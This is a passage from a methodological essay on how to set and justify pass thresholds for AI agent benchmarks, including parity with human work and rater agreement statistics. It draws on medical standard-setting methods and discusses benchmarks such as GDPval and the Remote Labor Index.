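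AgentLens has a further problem, because the test result that defines the two groups also affects the score. Sahoo and colleagues chose the score's weights to separate passing runs from failing ones, and they compare each run with others that passed. They chose the cut score of 47 using a version of the score that gave no points directly for passing the tests, but then applied it to a final version that gives 10. A passing run therefore needs only 37 points from the rest of the score to escape the "lucky" label, while a failing run needs 47 to count as close to a solution. If the bonus were removed and the cut score kept at 47, more passing runs would be labeled lucky.

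The bonus would also make passing runs score higher on average even if both groups had worked equally well. When Sahoo and colleagues remove the bonus to account for this, a randomly chosen passing run outscores a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time, though the tuned weights still favour the test result.

Removing the 10 points wouldn't make 47 a sound threshold for good process. The index finds the score that best separates runs that passed the tests from runs that failed. Sahoo and colleagues then use that score to separate good passes from lucky ones, though nobody judged which passes were good and which were lucky. A low score shows that a run looks more like a failure, but an unusual approach can also lower the score. They classified 15 of the 122 lucky passes as taking a valid route that the reference runs didn't include. When they rebuilt the references from a different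 selection of runs, the share of lucky passes fell from 10.7% to 8.3%.

Some medical studies make a similar substitution. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* compares doctors who have performed a procedure on newborns more than five times with those who have done it less often, and sets the cut score where the two groups' score curves cross. But a doctor's experience doesn't always match how well they perform on a given attempt. For AgentLens, software engineers could read a few dozen passing runs without seeing the scores and decide which show a process they would trust. A logistic curve fitted to those judgments would give a cut score for the question that Sahoo and colleagues asked.

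### Which agent tasks suit these methods

Panels can judge finished work when an expert can tell from the deliverable whether it is good enough, and when many deliverables share a rubric. Market reports, slide presentations and designs qualify. Code patches also qualify if someone scores them on quality, but if a patch has only a pass or fail from its tests, there is no scale on which to set a cut score. The methods are risky when serious faults are hard to see. A panelist who reads a polished financial model without opening its formulas may accept one that is badly wrong, so the panel needs the source files and enough time to check them.

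This method is harder to apply to a benchmark with many different tasks. Medical schools that use borderline regression calculate a cut score for each station and add the cut scores together. Doing the same for each task in EverydayBench would take about 50 deliverables per task, but the benchmark has only 19 for each of its 77 tasks. Pooling the deliverables from all the tasks would give a large sample, but it would require assuming that a score of 85% means the same quality in a travel plan as in a product comparison. The evaluators could test this assumption by collecting extra deliverables for a few tasks and checking whether the panel's 50% point is similar in each.

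The main drawback is time. If it takes an hour to judge a heat pump report and three analysts read each one, 60 reports take 180 hours. Zieky and Perie suggest aiming for at least 100 cases in each category, so judging enough accepted and rejected reports would take 600 hours or more. Tappan and colleagues needed only 18 hours of expert time, in a two-hour meeting of nine people, to set cut scores by both Angoff's method and the safety rule.

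The consultancy could reduce the 180 hours in two ways. First, it could work in rounds, as in Body of Work. The 25 reports that scored 9 to 11 or 19 to 20 took 75 hours and had little effect on the 50% point, so this would save much of that time. Second, it could collect verdicts during work it already does. In clinical examinations these methods take little extra work because the examiner is already watching the student. If analysts already review five agent reports a week, they could record a verdict on each before seeing its score, and would have 60 in 12 weeks.

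### Why the sample needs several agents and human work

A cut score based on one agent's work may not suit another's. Suppose one agent writes accurate reports with untidy charts, while another writes tidy reports with wrong figures. Among reports that score 16, the panel might send four out of five by the accurate agent and one out of five by the tidy one. A cut score based only on the accurate agent's reports would be too lenient for the tidy agent. Mixing their reports would put the 50% point near 16, which is too strict for the accurate agent and still too lenient for the tidy one. The organizers should fit a separate curve for each agent as well as the combined curve. If the agents' 50% points are far apart, the rubric has the wrong weights and no single cut score will work.

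A single agent's reports can also vary too little in quality. If they all score 17 or more, the panel will reject very few, and the organizers can't tell where acceptable work begins. A high standard can cause the opposite problem. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every deliverable in its test, so a panel that saw only those would have had no acceptable group.

Work by people can fill that gap. It also makes the panel less likely to accept a weak agent report simply because the others are worse. The organizers should remove the authors' names, since a panelist who knows that an agent wrote a report may judge it differently.

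Scoring human work also helps check the rubric. If past reports that clients accepted and used without complaint average only 14 points, a cut score of 16 would reject much of what the consultancy already sells. In that case, either the rubric deducts points for things clients don't care about, or the panel is holding agents to a higher standard than the consultancy holds its staff.

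## Setting a threshold by comparison with people

Once the consultancy has human reports in its sample, it could replace the rubric score with a direct comparison. It could compare an agent's report with one that an analyst wrote for the same brief and accept the agent's report if it is at least as good. Two prominent evaluations of AI agents on professional work use a version of this rule, which is a parity standard.

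### Parity and acceptability

An acceptability standard requires work to be good enough for its purpose, whether or not somebody else could do it better. Parity can be stricter or more lenient than that. If the analyst's report is the firm's best of the year, a slightly worse report from an agent fails the parity standard, even though the client would have been happy with it. If the analyst gave the market size as €4.2 billion instead of €2.4 billion, an agent's report with the same error can pass, even though the client can't use it.

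Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work used an acceptability standard, since an agent didn't have to match any particular employee's version.

### Blinded comparisons in GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The company recruited experts in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, and had them turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's deliverable. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

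In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 220 of these tasks. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more deliverables without being told who or what had made them. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the headline measure, with work that beat or tied with the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

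The blinding was imperfect, so a grader could sometimes guess which deliverable was the human's. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed such clues from file names but did not edit the content.

Newer models have since overtaken the experts. GPT-5.2 reached parity, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and in an updated set of results the top model wins or ties about 74% of the time. EconoTimes (October 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model, GPT-6 Astra.

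### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers. They include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, had human evaluators compare each agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and choose one of three grades:

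1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work meets the conditions for grade 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides.

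To pass, work therefore has to match the reference and be acceptable to a reasonable client. The second condition guards against poor references, because matching a bad deliverable isn't enough to pass. But the scale has no obvious score for work that is somewhat worse than the freelancer's and still acceptable. A 2 requires matching the reference, and a 1 is for work a client would reject. If evaluators give such work a 1, the automation rate understates how much of the agents' work clients could use.

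In October 2025 the best automation rate was 2.5%. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, but on only 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the rate would still be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. Fable 5's current figure is 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November the best rate was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

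Some of this rise may come from larger budgets and an added review step. The first agents could spend $30 on a project. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent reviewed each deliverable and sent it back for improvement. A buyer who runs the same model on a smaller budget, or without the reviewer, shouldn't expect the same rate.

GPT-5.2 matched the experts on GDPval but automated only 2.5% of the projects on the Index. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, their graders and the wording of their standards, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the gap. But "as good as a professional" clearly doesn't mean the same level of quality on every set of tasks.

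### An equal wins half the time

Suppose an agent's reports are as good on average as those of the consultancy's best analyst, with some a little better and some a little worse. If graders must always pick a winner, the agent wins about half the comparisons.

A suite threshold of 80% would therefore reject both this agent and a second analyst as good as the first. With parity as the task threshold, the firm would turn down half of the second analyst's reports, including many that clients would have paid for.

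Ties complicate this. If graders call a tie in a share *t* of comparisons and an equally good agent wins half of the rest, its rate of wins and ties is:

t + (1 − t) / 2 = (1 + t) / 2

When an agent wins as often as it loses, its combined rate of wins and ties is 50% with no ties, 60% with 20% ties, and 70% with 40% ties. An agent that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50% also has a combined rate of 50%. People often treat that rate as parity, even though this agent loses more often than it wins. The threshold for parity depends on how readily graders call a tie, which can change with their instructions.

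We can find that threshold by having a second professional do some of the tasks and putting their work through the same comparison. If the second professional wins or ties 62% of the time, then 62% is what an equal would score. The Index has only one human deliverable per project, so we can't use it to work out how a second freelancer would do, or how far an automation rate of 41.3% is below that freelancer's rate.

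A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. An agent that loses half its comparisons because of misplaced commas gets the same rate as one that loses half because it invented figures. For someone deciding whether to send an agent's reports to clients unchecked, the severity of the errors matters more than the win rate.

### How the choice of reference moves the line

If the analyst's own report has the wrong market size, parity with it means very little. Graders may not notice the error, since both reports look professional. They are least likely to catch an error that both reports share, because a comparison directs attention to differences. Neither blinding nor more comparisons with the same report would help.

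A sound reference can also be more or less demanding. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) compared the model GLM 5.2's work on GDPval's tasks with deliverables from experts working alone and from experts using AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts about half as often as it did the experts working alone. An AI model judged the work, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but it makes sense that the AI-assisted experts were harder to match.

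As more professionals work with AI, an up-to-date parity standard gets harder to meet. An agent could lose parity within a year even though its work is no worse and clients might be as satisfied as before. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that they could replace the human reference with ever stronger models, which would let GDPval keep tracking progress however good agents become. But the results would no longer show how an agent's work compares with a professional's.

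Zeinali and colleagues also estimate the dollar value of the agent's work. They credit a win or tie with the full value of the expert's time and a loss with nothing. They chose this rule to be conservative, and they acknowledge that losing work may have some use. A buyer should be wary of treating losing work as worthless, since a report that loses to an expert's may need only ten minutes of editing.

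### What parity has in its favour

Despite these problems, parity has an advantage over most of the pass marks benchmark designers now use. Nobody can justify choosing 85% over 80%, but a deliverable that a client bought is evidence of what at least one client found acceptable. Graders don't have to imagine a borderline agent or agree on a description of adequate work, because they have a finished example.

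Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. One project on the Index is to redraw an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, and to render it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's version looks far better than earlier models' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety considers it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded. The design would have earned full marks on a rubric that covered the stone and the two metals, unless the rubric's author had also thought to include the prongs.

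Rubrics would have caught many of the other failures. Scale Labs classified what went wrong in failed projects and found poor quality in 45.6% of them, incomplete work in 35.7% and technical problems with files in 17.6%. A missing file or a video that stops halfway is easy to include in a rubric. Comparison with a professional's work is therefore most justified for judging quality, and an evaluator could use a rubric for the rest.

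References can also be cheap when the work already exists. Freelancers received an average of $41 per sample, while the average project originally cost $633. However, a freelancer presumably sells a sample they are proud of, and only 240 of the 550 submissions made it into the Index. The references are therefore probably better than the typical job clients accept and pay for on these platforms.

A buyer can keep the advantages of comparison and avoid this strictness by using a barely acceptable report as the reference. The consultancy's analysts have already picked out past reports that were only just fit to send. If graders compare the agent's report with one of those, a report that is clearly good enough should win nearly every time, and one that wins about half the time is itself borderline. The comparison then measures whether the agent's report is acceptable, provided the analysts have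 checked the reference for serious errors.

### Norm-referenced cut scores

Parity is a norm-referenced standard whose norm group is a single person. The older rule sets the pass mark one standard deviation below the mean score of a whole group of candidates.

Suppose the consultancy has 200 trainee analysts write the heat pump report. Their scores on the 20-point rubric average 15.5, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a cut score one standard deviation below the average is 13.6. A report needs 14 points to pass, and 15% of the trainees fail. If next year's trainees all score two points higher, the cut score rises to 15.6 and 15% still fail, including some who would have passed the year before.

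This rule is easy to apply and needs no judgment about the work. It makes some sense where an employer knows from experience that about one trainee in seven is unsuitable.

### Hofstee's and Beuk's compromises

An absolute method, on the other hand, can produce an implausible failure rate. Suppose the panel recommends a cut score of 16 for the trainees, and half of them fail. The firm selected the trainees carefully, and most of their predecessors became competent analysts, so the cut score is probably too high. Willem Hofstee in 1983 and C. H. Beuk in 1984 each devised a method for weighing the two kinds of evidence.

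In Hofstee's method, each panelist gives the lowest and highest cut scores and the lowest and highest failure rates they could accept. The organizers average the answers, which in this example gives cut scores of 13 and 17 points and failure rates of 10% and 50%. They then draw a straight line from the lowest cut score paired with the highest failure rate to the highest cut score paired with the lowest failure rate. They also draw a curve of the actual failure rate at each cut score, and set the cut score where the line and the curve cross.

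In Beuk's method, each panelist gives a cut score and the pass rate they expect. Suppose the cut scores average 16, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the expected pass rates average 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The organizers draw a line through the point (16, 75%) whose slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 5 percentage points per point of score:

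pass rate = 75 + (10 / 2) × (cut score − 16)

The cut score is again where this line meets the actual results.

| Cut score | Trainees who fail | Hofstee's line | Trainees who pass | Beuk's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6% | 50% | 94% | 60% |
| 14 | 15% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| **15** | **30%** | **30%** | **70%** | **70%** |
| 16 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 17 | 70% | 10% | 30% | 80% |

Both methods lower the cut score to 15. Beuk's method adjusts the panel's two averages in proportion to how much panelists disagreed about each, so here each moves by half a standard deviation. If the cut scores had varied by only half a point, the slope would be 20 and the lines would cross at about 15.4, so a report would still need 16 points.

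Both methods are hard to reconcile with the professional guidance that a licensing body should not adjust its pass mark to control how many people pass. Boards can avoid the conflict by using the result as a check on the panel's recommendation. If the two numbers are far apart, the board should find out why before adopting either.

### Why a set of AI models is not a population

All three methods depend on knowing something about the candidates in advance. A 50% failure rate among the trainees was surprising because the firm had reasons to expect better of them. The nearly 30% failure rate at the University of California, Los Angeles, was suspicious for the same reason, and other evidence later suggested that many of the students who failed were good enough.

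Nobody has comparable grounds for saying what share of AI models should pass. In October 2025, the best agent failed 97.5% of the projects on the Index. That was a finding about the agents, whereas the same failure rate among experienced freelancers would have meant that the evaluators were too harsh.

A norm-referenced rule would pass every agent on Scale Labs' leaderboard of July 2026. The 15 entries have automation rates from 0.83% to 15.80%, with a mean of 3.9% and a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so the cut score would be about 0.1%. Adding the four results that Anthropic published in November raises the mean to 8.4% and the standard deviation to 10.3 percentage points. The cut score would then be below zero, so an agent that submitted nothing would pass.

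A compromise method would have a similar problem. If a panel required at least half of the 15 entries to pass, the suite threshold could not exceed 2.5% of projects.

The group's membership is also arbitrary. The leaderboard has three versions of the agent Manus and two settings of GPT-5.2, which could count as five candidates or as two. A medical school class has a definite size, but the number of AI models in the group depends on how many versions developers release and which ones an evaluator can afford to test.

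This affects Hofstee's method. Suppose the consultancy tests five agents whose reports average 18, 17, 16, 14 and 12 points. With the same answers from the panel, the lines cross at 14. Then it adds five outdated agents that each average 10 points. Even the lowest acceptable cut score, 13, fails 60% of the group, which is more than the panel's maximum of 50%. So the lines never cross, although the original five agents' work and the client's needs haven't changed.

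An evaluator who wants a norm group can use people instead. The 200 trainees' reports show what a known group can do on this task, and the evaluator can see where an agent's average falls among their scores. If the firm also knows which of those reports clients accepted, it has evidence for an absolute cut score and no longer needs the norm.

### Borrowed examination pass marks

Developers and researchers often compare a model's score on a medical or bar examination with the pass mark for people. Licensing bodies set these pass marks with qualified panels and careful procedures, but they set them for a particular kind of candidate, so the same marks may not be justified as thresholds for a model.

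Candidates for the American Board of Radiology's examinations, for example, are doctors who have spent years in supervised training. The panel doesn't need questions on whether they can recognize that a scan belongs to the wrong patient, ask a colleague for help or admit that they haven't finished, because they have practiced these things in training and their supervisors have watched them do so. The examination covers part of the job, and the board presumes that candidates can do much of the rest.

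An AI model with a passing score on a licensing exam has met only one of several requirements for a licence. A person who passes the bar exam but lacks a required degree or fails the character review doesn't get a licence. Licensing rules are conjunctive, meaning that candidates must meet every condition, and someone who borrows only the pass mark for a benchmark leaves out the others.

A person's exam score is also evidence of abilities that the exam doesn't test. Suppose the consultancy gives applicants a written test on market research with a pass mark of 70%, and finds that nine out of ten who score just above it later write usable reports. These applicants learned the material by studying and doing the work, so their knowledge and practical skill tend to go together. An agent could score 95% on the test and still have 30 in 100 of its reports fall below the cut score of 16. The 70% pass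 mark wouldn't be justified for that agent, because its test score isn't linked to practical skill as the applicants' scores are.

The agent's training data may also have included the questions or close copies of them. Examiners would throw out a human candidate's result if they learned that the candidate had seen the questions beforehand.

The pass mark cannot safely be used as a minimum either, because an agent that scores 60% from memory may do excellent work when it can search the literature. Failing the test would then predict the quality of its reports as poorly as passing does.

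A pass mark borrowed from a human exam may not be a single number. US states that use the same bar exam set their own pass marks, so one score can pass in one state and fail in another. Anyone who says a model "passed the bar" therefore needs to name the state. Even then, the result shows only that the model did at least as well on these questions as the weakest candidates who pass in that state.

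A borrowed pass mark is easier to defend if the test samples the work the agent will do, under the conditions in which it will do it. If the consultancy already has trainees write three reports for real briefs and passes those whose reports a partner would send, it can give an agent the same briefs and have the same partner judge its reports. The consultancy would still have to check separately for anything it takes for granted in a trainee, such as keeping a client's data confidential.

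## How well judges agree

A different partner judging the same briefs might accept different reports. A pass threshold is hard to defend if the verdict depends on who judged the work, which can happen in three ways. Members of a panel may recommend different cut scores. Two panels may settle on different cut scores. Or graders may score the same report differently, so that it passes with one and fails with another even though everyone accepts the cut score.

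Agreement within a panel doesn't guarantee agreement between panels, and neither guarantees that graders will agree on a score. Seven analysts may all recommend a threshold of 16 because they persuaded one another, while another seven would have chosen 18. Even if both panels chose 16, graders could still score the heat pump report anywhere from 14 to 18.

### Statistics for agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two graders reach the same verdict. Suppose two graders each read the same 100 reports and agree on 76 of them. If each passes 50 reports, they would agree on about 50 even if they chose at random. If each passes 80, random choices would agree on about 68, because both graders would pass 64 reports and both would fail 4. Agreement on 76 reports is much better evidence of a shared standard when the graders pass half the reports than when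 they pass 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The two analysts' kappa is 0.52 if each passes half the reports and 0.25 if each passes 80%.

On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as seriously as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. Krippendorff's alpha is more general, because it can use a different measure of disagreement for each kind of scale and still works when some ratings are missing:

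alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between the reports. If the reports' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the graders' errors have one of 1.5 points, the intraclass correlation is 3² / (3² + 1.5²) = 0.80. If one grader is always two points stricter than the others, some versions ignore the difference and others count it as disagreement. It should count when setting a pass threshold, because a stricter grader changes verdicts even while ranking the reports in the same order as everyone else.

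Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, matches these statistics to the designs they suit. The table adapts that guide.

| Statistic | Design it suits |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two graders judge every deliverable, as pass or fail or in other unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | The same two graders judge every deliverable on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more graders judge each deliverable in unordered categories, and the number per deliverable is constant |
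| Krippendorff's alpha | Three or more graders use an ordered or numerical scale, or some ratings are missing |
| Intraclass correlation | The same two graders give every deliverable a numerical score |

### Agreement within a panel

In *Standard setting*, George, Haque and Oyebode (2006) had seven clinicians apply Angoff's method to a 50-question psychiatry examination taken by 78 medical students in Birmingham. The clinicians agreed on what a borderline student was like, then rated the questions alone without seeing real results. Their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.82, which George and colleagues call very good.

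That figure describes the average of seven clinicians, and one clinician's ratings are much less reliable. If r is the reliability of a single judge, the reliability R of the average of k judges is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the average rating of seven judges (k = 7) has a reliability R of 0.82, the reliability r of a single judge's rating is only 0.39. An evaluator who plans to have one grader score each deliverable needs the single-judge figure, which can be far lower than the one a study reports.

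Six months later, three of the clinicians rated the same questions again as part of a new panel. Their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.59 to 0.74, so they were only moderately consistent with themselves.

The first panel's pass mark was 58%, and all 78 students passed. A norm-referenced pass mark, one standard deviation below the average, would have passed 66 of them, or 85%. George and colleagues admit that the norm-referenced rule was arbitrary, so this difference doesn't prove that the clinicians were too lenient. In another study they cite, Angoff's method was stricter, failing 56.5% of students when a norm-referenced rule failed 10.1%. The intraclass correlation shows that the seven clinicians rated the questions similarly, but the school can't use it to decide whether no students or 12 should fail.

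Judges can also contradict themselves within a single session. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart studied eight clinicians who rated two 90-question tests taken by 358 medical students in Nottingham. For each clinician, they worked out the ability a student would need to score exactly that clinician's pass mark. They then used an item response model to calculate such a student's chance of answering each question correctly, and compared it with the clinician's rating for that question.

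The average gap was 14 percentage points on both tests. On an index where 1 means perfect consistency, the clinicians averaged 0.78 and 0.79. Tavakol and colleagues don't consider errors of this size serious.

Some individual errors were much larger. On one question, two clinicians nearly agreed, giving borderline students an 80% and a 75% chance of success, but the model's estimates were 31% and 36%. Because the calculation starts from each clinician's own total, the overestimates and underestimates have to cancel out. It can therefore reveal contradictory ratings, but it can't show whether the pass mark is too high or too low.

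### Whether a second panel would choose the same cut score

Organizers usually estimate how much a cut score would vary between panels from the spread of opinion within one panel. If the panelists' cut scores have a standard deviation of s and there are n panelists, then:

standard error = s / √n

Suppose nine analysts recommend cut scores that average 16, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 0.5, so the cut scores of similar panels should average between about 15 and 17. The consultancy would need 36 analysts to halve the standard error.

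The formula assumes that the panelists are a random sample of the people who could have served and that they judge independently. Discussion breaks the second assumption. If the analysts' standard deviation falls to 0.6 after they talk, the standard error falls to 0.2, even though the consultancy has added no analysts. The formula also leaves out the effects of the method, the instructions and the choice of tasks, and any error that all the panelists share.

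These omissions can matter a great deal. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2018) compared the cut scores that nine schools set for the same 49 multiple-choice questions. Four schools chose 50%, one chose 55% and four chose 60%, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, although students at these schools perform about equally well. Individual ratings from 28 panelists at four of the schools had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so chance differences between panels of seven should produce a standard deviation of only about 2.8. The rest of the variation probably comes from the schools' different methods, and perhaps from local expectations of students.

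The schools agreed even less about individual questions. Correlations between pairs of schools ranged from −0.12 to 0.63, and from 0.22 to 0.63 among the five schools that used Angoff's method without requiring a consensus. We would expect a correlation of about 0.82 between two similar panels of seven, given George and colleagues' figure of 0.82. The examinations were different, but the contrast suggests that a reliability figure from one institution's panel is a poor guide to what another institution's panel would do.

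At one Australian school, panelists had to reach a consensus and gave 39 of 49 questions a rating of 50% regardless of difficulty. Their final ratings agreed perfectly but contained almost no information about the questions.

Convening a second panel is better than inferring its cut score from the first. Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015) investigated whether ratings and passing scores are replicable across different panels of experts. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) cite that study in *Insights into the Angoff method* as evidence that a panel's ratings change little between its first and second rounds. An organizer with more expert time available may therefore learn more from a second panel than from a second round.

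### How many panelists are enough

Shulruf and colleagues also simulated 4,900 Angoff panels, with 5 to 80 judges rating tests of 5 to 80 questions. They gave each simulated judge a level of strictness and accuracy. Because they set the true cut score themselves, they could measure how far each panel's cut score was from it.

For longer tests, adding judges beyond 15 to 20 made little difference. Shulruf and colleagues recommend about 15 judges for tests with 80 or more questions and at least 20 for tests with fewer than 15 questions. A second round of judging had almost no effect on accuracy. In that round, influential judges swayed the others, but nobody saw test results.

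Agreement among a panel's judges explained only 5.1% of the variation in how close the panel came to the true cut score. Judges who are all strict can agree closely on a cut score that is too high, and if a panel mixes strict and lenient judges, their scores can differ widely but still average close to the true one.

The simulation assumes that a true cut score exists and that strictness averages out across judges, so larger panels are bound to come closer to that score. Real experts might nearly all be too strict, in which case a larger panel would give a more precise estimate that is still too high.

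Shulruf and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate, by Jaeger, of 87 randomly chosen judges. That is the number needed for a 95% chance that the error doesn't exceed one test question. The gap between 15 and 87 comes largely from how much precision each researcher wanted. To keep the error within e points 95% of the time, a panel needs about:

n = (1.96 × s / e)²

On the Australian test, a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points equals 3.6 questions. Fifteen independent panelists would keep the error within 1.8 questions, and 50 would keep it within one question.

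Whether 1.8 questions is close enough depends on how many candidates score near the cut score. In the consultancy's trial, 25 of the 100 reports passed at a threshold of 16 but failed at 18, so two panels that chose those thresholds would disagree on a quarter of the reports.

### Agreement on a single deliverable

Patwardhan and colleagues report that when two experts compared the same pieces of work in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, they agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If every comparison had a winner and each side won half the time, graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be 0.42 for the experts and 0.32 for the automated grader, twice the gap in raw agreement. If ties were common, chance agreement would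 be lower and both kappas would be higher.

The experts spent more than an hour on each comparison on average, so their disagreements weren't a result of haste. Such disagreements would be a serious problem for a task threshold, because one expert could pass a deliverable that another would fail. They matter less for a model's overall win rate, because averaging 1,980 comparisons largely cancels out random disagreements, though not a preference that all the graders share.

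Two people each scored 72 components from 16 EverydayBench tasks on the five-point scale. Huang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.642 between the two people and an average of 0.628 between the AI judge and each person. A second comparison between the people gave 0.570. The AI judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

These figures are for component scores, and small disagreements about components can reverse a verdict. If a task has four equally weighted components, a one-point difference on one of them changes the overall score by five percentage points. Of the 1,463 deliverables in the test of different cutoffs, 376 (about a quarter) met the floor and scored within five points of the 85% cutoff, so a one-point disagreement about a single component could change the verdict on any of them.

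Differences in strictness also limit how well graders can agree. In K-Bench, the benchmark of scientific requests, the strictest AI judge approved 22% of runs and the most lenient approved 49%. Even if the lenient judge approved every run that the strict one did, the two would disagree on 27% of runs, and their kappa could not exceed 0.45.

### When almost every deliverable fails

Chance agreement is very high when almost nothing passes. If two graders each pass 2.5% of deliverables at random, they both fail about 95.06% and both pass about 0.06%, so they agree on about 95.1%.

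Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement for the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, when the best agent's rate was 2.5%. These two figures are not enough to tell whether the evaluators agreed more often than they would by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends on the share of individual votes to pass, while 2.5% is the share of projects that a majority of three evaluators passed. A project with one vote to pass and two to fail adds a pass vote but does not count toward the automation rate.

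We can estimate the share of votes that were to pass if we assume that the 94.4% figure is how often two evaluators gave the same pass-or-fail verdict. When three evaluators split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so a disagreement rate of 5.6% would mean that the evaluators split on 8.4% of deliverables. The six agents passed an average of 1.75% of projects, so most splits must have had only one vote to pass. On these figures, between 3.4% and 4.6% of all votes were to pass, and kappa was between 0.14 and 0.36, depending on how many passes were unanimous.

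If 94.4% is instead the share of deliverables on which all three evaluators agreed, the same calculation gives a kappa between 0.22 and 0.46. Both ranges would be somewhat higher if the researchers' audit of successful deliverables overturned any majority votes. Under either definition, the agreement is better than chance but much weaker than 94.4% suggests.

The voting rule also affects the pass rate. If the 94.4% agreement rate refers to pairs of evaluators, a rule requiring only one vote to pass would have accepted at least 8.4% of deliverables instead of 1.75%. Agents would still have failed most of the projects, so the study's main finding doesn't depend on the rule, but a comparison between agents with pass rates of 1.3% and 2.1% might.

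Chance agreement falls as agents improve and their pass rate rises toward 50%. By November 2026 the best automation rate was 41.3%, and two graders who each passed that share of work at random would agree 51.5% of the time. At that rate, 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. Mazeika and colleagues expect percentage agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex. Kappa could rise at the same time, so evaluators should publish both.

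### What published evaluations report

Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and related topics and found that 31 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Of those, 26 gave no recognized agreement statistic, and five gave only percentages. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, and five of the 55 involved no rating at all, so these counts don't estimate the rate across the whole field.

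Some of the 26 papers, including the original one on SWE-bench, describe benchmarks that a program grades. A program that applies a fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same answer, even when the rule is wrong. Caban gives the example of a check for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. A more useful measure for a program is how often its verdicts match those of a competent person.

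An automated grader can agree with people barely more than chance would predict. In a study by Gurram that Caban cites, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.835, but a program that searched for expected text had a kappa of only 0.049 with each of them. A single AI model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.567 and a panel of three models reached 0.432, so adding graders doesn't necessarily bring the verdict closer to a person's.

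Judges agree more when they can look up the answer than when they have to decide how good something is. Caban and three AI models also classified all 55 papers independently. Their alpha was 0.834 on which agreement statistic a paper reported, but only 0.536 on whether it had used a suitable one. Caban put the share of papers with a missing, incomplete or unsuitable statistic at 80%, while the four sets of classifications ranged from 61% to 84%. The two people who checked EverydayBench's grading had a kappa of 0.810 on whether a web page supported a claim and 0.642 on the quality of components.

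### Whether 0.80 is a sound minimum

Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory evaluations, 0.70 for judgments about safety and bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model can be deployed or meets regulations. Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, recommended 0.80 for reliable conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. None of these numbers is based on the consequences of a wrong verdict, so Glass's complaint about cut scores applies to them too.

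The same kappa can also describe different amounts of disagreement. If two graders each pass half of 100 reports, a kappa of 0.80 means that they disagree about ten. Kappa also becomes unstable when few deliverables pass. If two graders each pass six of 240 deliverables and have five of the six in common, they disagree about two, and their kappa is 0.83, above the highest of Caban's minimums. If they have only four in common, it is 0.66, below the lowest.

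The intraclass correlation also depends on which reports are sampled. The graders with an intraclass correlation of 0.80 were scoring reports with a standard deviation of 3 points. If they scored only reports near the cut score, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the same graders would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.47. An evaluator could raise it again by adding some terrible reports that nobody would pass, but agreement on those reports doesn't help decide whether a 15 should have been a 16.

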